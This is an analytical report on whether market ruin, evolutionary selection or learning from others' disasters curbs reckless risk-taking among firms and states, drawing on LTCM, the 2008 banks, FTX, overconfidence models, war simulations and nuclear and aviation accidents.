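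After a good period, optimists have more to lend. Borrowing rises and interest rates fall, so lenders accept worse terms for the same risk. A cautious lender grows poorer relative to optimists throughout a long boom, even if she is right about how it will end.

Good judgement can create the shared-risk problem from the mathematics of betting. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) considers fund managers who all try to maximize their chances of survival. They all choose the same diversified portfolio, so an unlikely market downturn eventually closes all their funds at once. Managers with odd portfolios are individually more likely to fail, but a few survive that downturn because they happen to hold assets that keep their value.

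### Other people's money

In the coin example, traders bet only their own money. Most firms also bet other people's money, and limited liability means their owners can lose no more than they put in.

Suppose an owner puts $4 million into a firm and borrows another $96 million (ignoring interest). The firm makes an investment that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $12 million, so it loses $1 million on average. But the owner either gains $10 million or loses only the initial $4 million, for an average gain of $3 million. The lenders bear the other $8 million of any loss, so they lose $4 million on average. The owner therefore has a reason to take a gamble that loses money overall. Lenders who understood this would charge more interest or refuse to lend, unless they expected a rescue.

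Limited liability can also protect an owner from ruin when her firm fails. If she has other wealth, her own loss is crippling at worst, and she can found another firm and gamble again.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund that began trading in 1994. Two of its partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. The fund bet that gaps between the prices of closely related securities would narrow. Each gap was small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the profits large. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of capital and had borrowed about $125 billion, so a fall of less than 4 per cent in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital.

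In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its domestic debt, frightened investors rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps widened. LTCM lost 44 per cent of its capital that month, and by late September it had about $400 million left. It had returned roughly 20, 43, 41 and 17 per cent after fees in its first four years. A dollar invested at the start and left in the fund would have grown to about $2.80 and then shrunk to about 25 cents.

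The partners and the remaining outside investors bore most of the loss. LTCM had returned $2.7 billion to outside investors at the end of 1997, and they kept their profits, though many had wanted to stay in. After the loss, fourteen banks put in about $3.6 billion for 90 per cent of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York organized the deal but contributed no money. The rescue mainly protected the banks, which had lent to LTCM on generous terms and feared that a sudden sale of its assets would damage their own holdings. It hardly helped the partners, who kept a share of the remaining 10 per cent.

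More careful rivals had been at a disadvantage while the fund prospered. A fund that holds $25 of assets for each dollar of capital can earn 40 per cent on its capital from trades that make only 1.6 per cent on the assets. A rival that made the same trades without borrowing would have earned little for its investors in 1996.

LTCM's failure did not end its partners' careers either. Its founder, John Meriwether, opened a new fund in 1999 with a similar strategy and less borrowing. He closed it after it lost 44 per cent between September 2007 and February 2009.

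### The banks of 2008

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, had about $30 of assets for every dollar of capital at the end of 2007. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2008 with debts of more than $600 billion. Its shareholders lost their entire investment, and its creditors lost a great deal.

The executives who had taken the risks at Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns did better than their banks, which failed in 2008. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at each bank received a total of about $1 billion at Lehman and $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. They kept this money when the banks failed. They also lost large sums on the shares they still held, so they had not planned on failure.

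Rescues saved many others. The American government invested about $245 billion in banks, starting with nine of the largest, whether they wanted the money or not. Citigroup received $45 billion and a guarantee covering about $300 billion of its assets. Its shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value, but its lenders avoided heavy losses and the bank stayed in business. The government eventually got back more than it had invested in banks, but this did not restore the selection that the rescue had prevented, because lenders had learned that lending to a large, reckless bank could be safe.

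Selection was harsher on small banks. About 465 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012, most of them small, while the largest increased their share of the industry.

Caution had put banks at a disadvantage during the boom. In July 2007 Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the *Financial Times* that while the music was playing the bank had to get up and dance. JPMorgan Chase had cut back on subprime mortgages in 2006 and fell behind rivals in packaging mortgage debt, but it stayed strong enough to benefit from the crash. In 2008 it bought Bear Stearns for $10 a share, compared with about $170 early the year before, and took over the banking business of Washington Mutual for $1.9 billion. Of the three cases, this is the best example of a more careful firm gaining from others' recklessness. But the purchase of Bear Stearns depended on a $29 billion loan from the Federal Reserve,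 and millions of people, most of whom had no say in what the banks did, lost their jobs in the recession that followed.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, openly defended the kind of betting that the Kelly rule forbids. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying this one. Bankman-Fried said, with some qualifications, that he would play, and that he would keep playing double or nothing. The chance that any Earth remains after 20 rounds is about one in 700,000.

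Investors valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022. FTX had secretly lent customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. When customers rushed to withdraw their money that November, about $8 billion was missing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy within days. The judge who later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for lenders to Alameda.

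No government rescued FTX, and Binance, a larger exchange, withdrew from a tentative agreement to buy it. Even so, under a plan the bankruptcy court approved in 2024, most customers were due to receive somewhat more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. But the price of bitcoin had more than tripled by then, so customers who had held bitcoin were still much worse off than if FTX had kept it safe.

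FTX's collapse fits the mathematics of overbetting, but it is not a pure test because much of the money Bankman-Fried staked belonged to people who had not agreed to the bet. While FTX was growing, it also drew customers and investment away from exchanges that kept deposits separate. More prudent exchanges did not clearly benefit from its failure. Binance's share of trading rose in the following months, and in 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

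### From firms to states

In the theorems, a steady stream of losing bets eliminates a mistaken trader. States have no comparable market. If a government wrongly believes that a dangerous technology is safe, a neighbour that knows better has almost no way to profit from the error before the accident happens. In economic terms the market is incomplete, and in an incomplete market a mistaken trader can survive, as Blume and Easley's optimistic saver does.

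Traders also keep whatever they do not lose in the market. Drokin and Zhitlukhin (2020), in *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game*, prove that one investment strategy keeps its user's share of total wealth from ever shrinking towards zero, whatever the other investors do. This is possible because a richer investor in their game can outbid a poorer one but cannot take her money by force, whereas a state that has fallen behind has no such protection.

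Bankruptcy courts limit the damage when a firm fails. They stop creditors from grabbing assets, share out what remains and let staff and equipment move to other firms. No court does this for a failed state or civilization. Its collapse may destroy most of what it had, leaving less for more careful survivors.

Replacement also works differently in markets than among states and civilizations. New traders constantly enter markets, and failed ones can return, as Meriwether did with his second fund, so recklessness persists however often reckless traders fail. New states are rare and new civilizations rarer, so fewer reckless newcomers replace those that are lost. But new entrants also replenish a market after a bad year, while a world that loses half its states to their own mistakes may have to manage with the other half for a very long time.

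Financial rescues have a closer parallel among states. The banks saved LTCM, and the government saved Citigroup, because they expected the failures to hurt them too. For a similar reason, the United States began paying in the early 1990s to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union, its rival for four decades, because it feared where they might end up. The more a reckless actor's ruin would harm others, the more reason its prudent neighbours have to prevent it at their own expense.

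## When overconfidence and aggression beat caution

Overconfidence can help an actor when rivals compete for something that nobody owns yet, even though an overconfident trader loses money to whoever bets against him. An actor that overrates its own strength will claim prizes that a more careful one would leave alone, and sometimes nobody resists. Such an actor is reckless in effect without having chosen to accept a higher risk, since it believes the risk is small.

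### A contest for an unclaimed prize

In 2011, the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model of how overconfidence might evolve, which van Veelen and Nowak (2011) explain in a short commentary, *Evolution*. In the model, two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource.

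| | Rival claims | Rival backs off |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player claims | r − c | r |
| Weaker player claims | −c | r |
| Player backs off | 0 | 0 |

If both players could judge each other's strength perfectly, the stronger would claim the resource and the weaker would concede it, and neither could do better by being biased. Suppose instead that each player misjudges the other's strength by a fixed margin, too high as often as too low, and claims the resource whenever she thinks she is stronger.

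Now make one player slightly overconfident. She will act differently from an unbiased player in only two situations, which are equally common:

- She is stronger than her rival by just under the margin but has overestimated him. An unbiased player would back off, but she claims. Her rival also claims half the time, and loses. Her average payoff is r − c/2.
- She is weaker by just over the margin but has underestimated him. Again she claims and an unbiased player would not. Her rival is too far ahead to misjudge who is stronger, so he always fights, and she loses c.

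Overconfidence therefore pays if r − c/2 is greater than c, which means

r > 1.5c.

If a fight costs 10 and the prize is worth 20, the overconfident player gains 15 in the first situation and loses 10 in the second, so overconfidence spreads. If the prize is worth only 10, she gains 5 and loses 10, and an unbiased player does better. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) give the same threshold in *The evolution of error*. For errors that vary continuously, they give a lower threshold of 0.7 times the cost of a fight, so overconfidence can spread even when the prize is worth less than a fight costs.

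Unbiased players do worse above the threshold because they sometimes leave prizes to weaker rivals. They also avoid some losing fights, but when prizes are valuable, this saves them less than the prizes they give up are worth. More overconfidence stops helping once a player overrates herself by the full margin of error. At that point she never backs off from a weaker rival, so any further confidence only adds fights she will lose.

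Below the threshold, overconfidence need not disappear. Van Veelen and Nowak note that a population can settle into a stable mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals. The overconfident do well against the underconfident, who leave them prizes, but badly against one another. If everyone either overrates or underrates themselves by the full margin, the overconfident share of the mixture is

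(3r − c)/(r + 2c).

Two thirds of these players are overconfident when a fight costs as much as the prize is worth, and a fifth are when it costs twice as much. Overconfident players disappear only when a fight costs at least three times the prize.

### When losing a fight means ruin

In this model a fight has a fixed cost, and a loser goes on to compete again. To see what happens as the cost approaches ruin, suppose that a fight takes a fraction c of each player's wealth and that the prize adds r times her wealth. In a large population whose members face separate risks, average payoffs still decide which type spreads, so the threshold remains 1.5c. A single actor that keeps entering such contests has to consider its geometric-mean growth, and overconfidence helps it only if

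(1 + r)(1 + r − c)(1 − c)² > 1.

The table gives the smallest prize that makes slight overconfidence worthwhile, as a multiple of a player's wealth.

| Cost of a fight | Large population, separate risks | Single actor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of wealth | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 1.35 | 9.5 |
| 99% | 1.49 | 99.5 |
| 100% | 1.5 | no finite prize |

As with a growth advantage, no prize can make up for total ruin when a single actor keeps taking the risk.

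The model also leaves out harm to bystanders. Suppose each fighter loses 10 and everyone else loses 8. A fighter is then only 2 worse off than the rest of the population, so overconfidence spreads whenever the prize is worth more than 3. If bystanders lost nothing, the prize would have to be worth more than 15. If a fight harms everyone equally, any prize is enough.

A potentially ruinous fight can still be worth the risk if backing off is ruinous too. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues mention that small birds take more risks when foraging towards the end of the day, when they must find enough food to survive the night. They also cite models in which lethal fighting evolves if the stakes are high enough. A state that expects a rival's victory to destroy it is in a similar position, so the assumption that a player who backs off loses nothing would be false.

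*The evolution of error* places overconfidence within a broader theory called error management. When one kind of mistake does more harm than another, selection favours a bias towards the less harmful one. People set smoke alarms to go off too often because a false alarm does much less harm than an undetected fire. For the same reason, animals do well to overestimate the danger from predators somewhat, losing a little food but avoiding death. The theory therefore predicts overconfidence only where missing an opportunity is worse than trying and failing, and excessive caution where a single mistake can be fatal.

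These biases evolved in response to past losses, and Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues warn that they may cause harm in modern conditions. If a new weapon makes fighting far more destructive, confidence that was once an advantage may persist long after the ratio of the prize to the losses from fighting has fallen below the threshold.

### A simulated world of states

States usually have several neighbours and may fight many wars, so a contest between two individuals is only a rough guide to their behaviour. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated 50 states on a map of 900 provinces. Each state multiplied its own resources by a confidence factor when deciding whether to fight. A state with 100 units and a factor of 2 would act as if it had 200 and attack a neighbour that had 150. Neighbours saw its true strength, so its overconfidence could not frighten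 them into giving way. The median factor was 1 at the start, so the states were unbiased on the whole.

In each round, every state

1. collected one unit of resources from each of its provinces;
2. found the neighbour that it thought it had the best chance of defeating, and attacked if it put that chance above 50 per cent;
3. divided its resources among all the wars it was fighting;
4. won or lost each war with a probability that depended on the resources both sides had really committed;
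5. took one province from any state that it defeated, and lost one to any state that defeated it.

Provinces became independent if an enemy captured their capital or cut them off from it, and these new states inherited the old state's confidence.

Overconfident states came to dominate the simulation, even though they fought extra wars against stronger opponents. In most runs only one state remained at the end, and it was typically overconfident. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman repeated the simulation with 162 combinations of settings, varying the size and shape of the map, the number of states, how decisive superior resources were, and the initial spread of confidence. The median confidence factor at the end was above 1 for every combination, averaging 1.6 and ranging from 1.05 to 3.1. States with extremely high or extremely low confidence did badly.

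### Many wars, weak victims and high thresholds

Overconfident states lose a larger share of their wars, but as a group they benefit from fighting many. Suppose a hundred states each start five wars and have a 40 per cent chance of winning each. On average, one of them wins all five and gains five provinces, while a state that never attacks gains none. In the simulation, conquered provinces also supply resources, so early winners find later wars easier. Most overconfident states fail, but the state that ends up with the whole map is likely to be an overconfident one.

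Van Veelen and Nowak make the same point with roulette. People who overrate their skill play more often and lose money on average, but the biggest winners will also be people who played often. If only the top performers survive, selection can favour overconfidence even when it lowers the average payoff.

Overconfident states also gain from joint attacks. Each state looks for the easiest target, so several may attack the same weak neighbour in one round and force it to split its forces. They can do this without any agreement. A defensive alliance does require agreement, and the simulation includes no such alliances. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman accept that defensive alliances could reduce the advantage of overconfidence. In Cusack and Stoll's earlier simulations, states that joined such alliances outlasted belligerent ones. The survival of cautious states in these models may therefore depend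 mostly on whether they can form alliances.

The result also changes with the odds states require before they attack. If every state waits until it thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of victory, an accurate state will pass up a war it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, while an overconfident one may attack. Overconfidence then does even better than in the main simulations. If states attack at odds below 50 per cent, accurate states already start too many losing wars, and underconfident states do better. Overconfidence thus helps partly by offsetting an overly demanding rule, much as mistaken beliefs can offset excessive caution among Datta and Sethi's investors.

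Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman liken a high attack threshold to a world in which defence is, or seems, easier than attack. But in all their simulations, equal forces had equal chances of winning. A real defensive advantage would make attackers lose more often. Changing the threshold alters only the states' willingness to attack, so it does not show whether overconfidence would survive those defeats.

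### A war with no catastrophe in it

At first, the loser of a war in the simulation lost one province and the winner lost nothing. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman then made each side also lose resources in proportion to the forces its opponent had committed. As these losses grew, the median confidence of the surviving states fell, and overconfident states prevailed only while the losses were fairly low. The researchers add that real leaders often take the spoils of war without personally bearing its losses, so heavy losses to a state may not restrain the people who decide whether to fight.

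Even with these costs, the simulation differs from a world of dangerous technology in two ways. When a state disappears, its provinces remain as productive as before, usually under a neighbour's control, and wars do not harm states that stay out of them. The hazard rate of self-inflicted catastrophe is effectively zero, so only a stronger enemy or bad luck in battle can stop a reckless state from reaching a decisive advantage.

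Even a small chance of catastrophe in each war would make a large difference. A state that starts with an average of 18 provinces has to win about 880 wars to control the map, because it takes one province at a time. If each war had a one in a thousand chance of destroying everyone, the world would have at most a 41 per cent chance of lasting until the final victory. If the risk per war were one in a hundred, the world's chance of lasting that long would be about one in 7,000.

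The premise that new reckless actors do not replace the lost ones also fails in the simulation. When an overconfident state loses its capital, it can split into several states, each as overconfident as the original, so its collapse may increase the number of reckless actors.

### Beliefs, bluffs and punishment

Biologists and philosophers have questioned whether such models explain overconfidence at all. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, distinguish a biased belief from a biased outcome, which is behaviour worse than the best available. They point out that a biased belief can still lead to the best behaviour, and argue that explanations based on success in conflicts are still lacking in crucial respects.

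An accurate player could behave exactly like an overconfident one. She could know that her rival is probably a little stronger and still claim the prize, because he might back off. In Johnson and Fowler's model, selection therefore favours a willingness to claim, whatever the player believes. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues suggest that selection may have produced overconfidence because a simple bias needs less information and is quicker than working out the odds.

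Others doubt that the theory fits the evidence on people. *Overconfidence is universal?* tested four populations and found systematic differences in overconfidence that depended on the domain, people's knowledge of the task and their incentives. It also notes that the model can just as well produce underconfidence. Johnson and Fowler could explain why people are overconfident only by speculating that, during human history, prizes were usually large compared with the losses from competing for them. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that the error-management account of unrealistic optimism has conceptual problems and that some of the data contradict it.

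Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016) extended the contest in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*. Their players competed within social networks and could also bluff by exaggerating their strength to others. Overconfidence and bluffing both spread, but bluffing tended to reach higher levels, and punishment was generally more effective against it. Sanctions on states may similarly discourage empty threats more easily than sincere mistakes, though the model is too simple to establish this.

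### Evidence from real wars

States often start wars they go on to lose. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman cite counts of wars between states in which the initiator lost between a quarter and half of the wars since 1500, and more than half of those since 1945. Their sources include Wang and Ray's 1994 study of wars involving great powers since 1495.

These figures are weak evidence of overconfidence. A state that correctly estimated its chance of victory at 60 per cent would still lose 40 per cent of such wars, and it might reasonably fight at worse odds if the potential gains were large or the alternative were conquest. The counts also leave out wars that cautious states chose not to start, including those they would have won. In the models, such missed opportunities are the disadvantage of caution. The counts also record whether a state was defeated but not whether it survived, so they cannot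 show whether states that started wars lasted longer than states that did not.

Surveys measure overconfidence more directly, but in individuals. Van Veelen and Nowak mention a survey of a million high-school students in which 70 per cent rated themselves above average as leaders and 2 per cent below average. The survey does not show how a government will judge its chances in a war after hearing from generals, allies and critics.

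Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman think overconfidence may have helped states in the past through conquest, but they do not claim that it still does. In their view, wars have since become harder to benefit from because voters tolerate fewer casualties, other countries intervene against aggressors and nationalist insurgents resist occupation. They expect overconfidence to remain common among leaders anyway because it is deeply rooted in human psychology.

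## Learning from other actors' disasters

This report has so far treated ruin as the main check on recklessness, but governments and firms can also change course after seeing someone else's disaster. If reckless actors learn this way, caution could spread while most of them survive.

### Learning compared with elimination

Elimination makes a population prudent only if there are many actors to lose, a long time to lose them in, and few new reckless ones. The last condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose ruin shrinks the reckless actors' wealth relative to that of the prudent by a net 1 per cent a year, after allowing for their faster growth. Meanwhile one prudent actor in a thousand turns reckless each year, perhaps because a new government takes over. If ρ is the reckless share of all wealth, it changes each year by

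0.001(1 − ρ) − 0.01ρ(1 − ρ).

The two terms balance when ρ is 0.1, so the reckless share settles at about a tenth. Biologists use the same calculation for harmful mutations that keep arising while selection removes them. A population that starts half reckless takes about two centuries just to get down to a fifth. If 1 per cent or more of prudent actors turned reckless each year, prudent actors would eventually disappear.

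Learning has the opposite effect. If 1 per cent of reckless actors also reformed each year, their permanent share would fall from 10 to about 5 per cent. A dramatic disaster might reform many of them at once without destroying them. Learning matters most when some catastrophes are shared, because reckless actors can reform before one hits everybody. The table gives the chance that the world avoids a shared catastrophe, starting from the earlier figures for elimination alone.

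| Reckless actors | Shared fraction (q) | Elimination alone | All learn after three disasters | All learn after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 35% | 73% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 13% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 37% | 97% | 99% |

These figures flatter learning, since they assume that every actor draws the right lesson and never forgets it.

### Rockets, surgeons and banks

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, looked for such learning among organizations that launch rockets into orbit. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, organizations retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 per cent of what they had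 learned from successes.

Some of this apparent learning may come from the statistical method. Such studies usually predict each outcome from running totals of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied that method to random data, in which nobody learned anything, and routinely found statistically significant "learning". One reason is that each run of successes between two failures ends in a failure. Within a run, failure therefore seems more likely as successes accumulate, and a higher total of past failures then seems to make failure less likely.

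The same paper tested liver transplants. The usual method found an effect about half as large in real records as in random data. A better method, applied to almost 112,000 transplants, showed that after a patient died within a day, the next operation at that hospital was no safer, and in fact slightly riskier. The paper doesn't claim to refute the rocket study, but it gives good reason to distrust the size of the effect that study reported.

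An organization cannot learn from a failure that ruins it, so whether others learn matters more here. Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, describe a study of heart surgeons whose results improved more with their own successes than with their own failures, but also improved with their colleagues' failures. The reviewers suggest that surgeons blamed their own failures on circumstances and their colleagues' on mistakes, so they looked harder for lessons in their colleagues' failures. Railway companies whose accidents cost more than their peers' also learned mainly from those peers.

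Running totals of other firms' failures are less prone to the statistical trap because they exclude the firm's own results. But these totals only rise, and equipment usually improves over the same years, so researchers may mistake the effect of better equipment for learning.

Research on banks addresses ruin more directly because it measures survival. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that American banks benefited more from failures and near-failures in their own area than from distant ones. They also benefited more from other banks' near-failures than from their outright failures, although there was no such difference for thrifts (savings institutions). According to Dahlin and colleagues, people in the industry explained that a failed bank disappears and its rivals forget it, while one that recovers can tell others what went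 wrong and how it got out of trouble. Actors may therefore learn less from another's total ruin than from a crippling loss that the other survives.

Actors can also learn the wrong lesson from a handful of disasters. Kim, Kim and Miner (2009), in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, studied American commercial banks founded between 1984 and 1998. Recovering from near-failure improved a bank's chances of survival only after it had done so enough times, and having only a few recoveries reduced those chances. The researchers think managers with few cases to compare credit the wrong decisions and become overconfident. Rival states will usually have only a few disasters to learn from with any new technology.

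### Accident investigation in civil aviation

Airlines have a system for learning from one another's crashes. Under international rules dating from 1951, the country where an airliner crashes investigates the accident, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, can take part. Under the rules, the investigators' only aim is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. They normally publish their findings, so competitors can read them.

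Rivals were already learning this way when jet travel began. The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952, and two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered its internal pressure until it split, which showed that the metal fatigued far sooner than the designers had expected. The American manufacturers Boeing and Douglas took this finding into account when designing their own jets, and Boeing's 707 later outsold the Comet many times over.

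Later evidence supports this. Dahlin and colleagues report that airlines learn from other airlines' accidents as well as their own, and learn more from accidents with complicated causes than from those with simple causes. They also report that over about 25 years the risk of train accidents fell by 70 per cent and the risk of dying in a car accident by half, while hospitals made little or no progress in reducing deaths from error. Hospital errors harm one patient at a time, staff often don't report them, and managers tend to blame the person most directly involved.

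Airlines are unusually well placed to learn from each other's crashes. An airline can't hide a crash, it usually stays in business afterward, and its competitors often fly the same aircraft. A crash may also scare passengers away from flying in general, so competitors have a reason to help prevent the next one.

Boeing responded to the Comet's failure by building safer jets, which were easier to sell, rather than giving up jets. Launch companies also gain from learning to fail less often, and banks from learning to avoid bad loans. Abstaining from a technology brings no such reward, so evidence that organizations learn to operate more safely is only weak evidence that they would learn to abstain.

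### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power is a better test of restraint, because some countries gave it up. Every government could see the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 and the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, but their responses differed widely.

| Country | After Chernobyl | After Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its last reactors in 1990 | Voted against building new ones |
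| Germany | Finished the reactors under construction but began no more | Closed eight reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023 |
| France | Went on building | Strengthened its reactors and kept them |
| Japan | Went on building | Shut down all its reactors and began restarting them in 2015 |
| China | Went on with its first commercial reactors | Stopped approving new ones for over a year, then resumed |

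Dependence on nuclear power explains part of the difference. Reactors supplied only a small share of Italy's electricity in 1986 and about 70 per cent of France's, so Italy could give up nuclear power more easily.

The specific lessons of both accidents were narrow. At Chernobyl, inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, and the building around the reactor was too weak to contain an explosion. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the backup generators that the cooling systems needed. A country that learned only these lessons would have fixed similar faults in its own plants and kept the plants running, as France did. Operators around the world founded an association in 1989 to share their experience of faults and accidents.

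German chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's reactors in 2010, but reversed the decision within months of Fukushima. Merkel said the accident had changed her view because it had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. If Japanese experts had misjudged the danger, German experts might have done so too.

On a rough calculation, Fukushima should have doubled Merkel's estimate of the risk of a major nuclear accident in Germany. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,000 years, with one accident on Chernobyl's scale. If every reactor were equally dangerous, Germany's 17 would have had about a 2.4 per cent chance of a similar accident over another 20 years. Counting Fukushima as a second such accident raises the estimate to about 5 per cent. That increase could have tipped the decision for a government already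 close to closing the plants, but Merkel's had just decided to keep them open.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that closing Germany's nuclear plants led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because power stations burned more coal. United Nations agencies and other bodies estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. A 5 per cent chance of 4,000 deaths over 20 years amounts to 200 expected deaths, fewer than the estimated toll of the closures in a single year. Other estimates of Chernobyl's toll are much higher, and an accident can also make land uninhabitable. But if the estimate for coal is even roughly right, Germany overreacted, at least in terms of deaths.

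### Why actors miss the lesson

The Soviet Union had its own warnings before Chernobyl. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown, and tests at another plant in 1983 revealed a problem with the control rods. Officials did not properly warn Chernobyl's operators. Such secrecy is more likely with military technology, because an actor that admits an accident also tells rivals what it is building.

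Some failures go unseen even though nobody hides them. The organizational researcher Jerker Denrell, whose work Krakovsky (2004) describes, points out that firms with unsuccessful strategies close or change course, so later observers see mostly the risk-takers who succeeded.

A near miss leaves plenty of evidence but is easy to misread. In late 2002, a piece of insulation came off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. The mission succeeded, so NASA investigated very little, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A few months later, another piece of insulation damaged Columbia, leading to the deaths of all seven crew members. Investigators then recommended 29 changes.

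Airlines still make the same mistake, though less often. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from a near miss only if it belonged to a recognized category that had already caused accidents. Steep, fast approaches had worked at Burbank, California, before a Southwest Airlines jet made one in 2000 and ran off the end of the runway.

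A near miss can be hard to interpret, even for careful observers. During one month at four American airports, no aircraft collided on the taxiways, but on 40 occasions two came within three seconds of a possible collision. Madsen and colleagues ask whether an airport with more of these incidents is more dangerous or just better at moving aircraft close together. A state that has survived several nuclear false alarms can also interpret its record either way.

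Observers may also decide that they are more competent than the victims were. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia within five months, the American congressman Sam Graves said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Investigators found that a flaw in the flight-control software played a central part in both crashes. Dahlin and colleagues cite a review of industrial accidents which found that earlier investigators had blamed operators for 70 to 80 per cent of them, although operators had caused only 30 to 40 per cent. The tendency to blame failures on other people's mistakes may have helped the heart surgeons, but it becomes dangerous when it lets observers conclude that they don't need to change anything themselves.

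Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, had warnings from abroad and from its own engineers. In 1999 a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment, and France then improved flood protection at its plants. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami at Fukushima could exceed 15 metres. It had not raised its defences when a wave of about that height struck three years later.

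Actors can't learn from others' disasters if the first one kills everyone, as a nuclear test would have done if it had ignited the atmosphere. Restraint against such dangers has to come from foresight.

### When memory fades

Organizations also forget lessons over time. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found that firms alternate between learning and forgetting. They studied 146 pharmaceutical companies between 1997 and 2004, according to *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review. After a serious drug error, companies ran more extensive clinical trials and published more about the results. Later, they came to see launching new products and cutting costs as more urgent. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists staff turnover, reorganization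 and complacency after a long period without accidents among the causes of repeated mistakes.

Preventing accidents can weaken learning. In a simulation in Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, firms that emphasized safety more made fewer errors and so learned less from failure. The model uses no new data, but airlines may face this problem now that their accidents are so rare.

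The rocket study suggests that organizations lose 11 per cent of a lesson in the first year. If they go on losing 11 per cent of what remains each year, half the lesson is gone after six years, and about 14 per cent is left after 17 years, the interval between the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and that of Columbia. Even if a disaster at first removed the danger completely, and the danger returned only as the lesson faded, an industry that would otherwise have a disaster every 20 years on average would still have one about every 27 years.

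Competition makes it harder to keep acting on a lesson. Two equal states might both give up a dangerous technology after seeing a third ruin itself with it. The technology would add 2 percentage points to annual growth and carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of ruin. One state takes it up again after ten years, while the other waits thirty. The first has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding ruin over those extra 20 years, and if it does, it ends up about one and a half times as large as the second. So the state that waits longer will probably see its rival outgrow it without any disaster, which makes its own caution look like a mistake.

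Laws can preserve restraint after memories fade, but governments can repeal them. In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States, Sweden decided to abandon nuclear power by 2010. By 2010 it had closed only two of its twelve reactors, and that year its parliament voted to allow replacements for the rest. Belgium passed a law in 2003 to phase out its reactors and repealed it in 2025. We can't tell from the reversals alone whether these countries forgot why they were afraid or sensibly corrected an overreaction as worries about climate change and gas supplies grew.

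Airlines can retain the lessons of accidents partly because regulators turn many of the investigators' recommendations into rules for every carrier they oversee. An airline that forgets an accident still has to follow the rules, so it gains little advantage over its competitors by forgetting sooner. Rival states can get the same protection only through agreements that bind them all, and an agreement signed after a disaster has to remain in force after the fear that prompted it fades.

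## What the records of surviving risk-takers show

Actors can study both those who survived a risk and those it ruined. Suppose 100 reckless actors each have a 5 per cent chance of ruin every year. After fifty years, about eight remain on average. Someone who examines only these eight will find 400 combined years without a catastrophe, although each still has a 5 per cent chance of ruin in the coming year. Judging a strategy only from those who used it and survived is called survivorship bias.

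### What fifty safe years prove

A clean record is still worth something. Suppose an observer chooses one actor at the start and thinks its yearly risk is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent. An actor at the higher risk has a 7.7 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, and one at the lower risk has a 78 per cent chance. If the actor does last, the probability that it faces the lower risk rises from 50 per cent to

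0.778 / (0.778 + 0.077) = 91 per cent.

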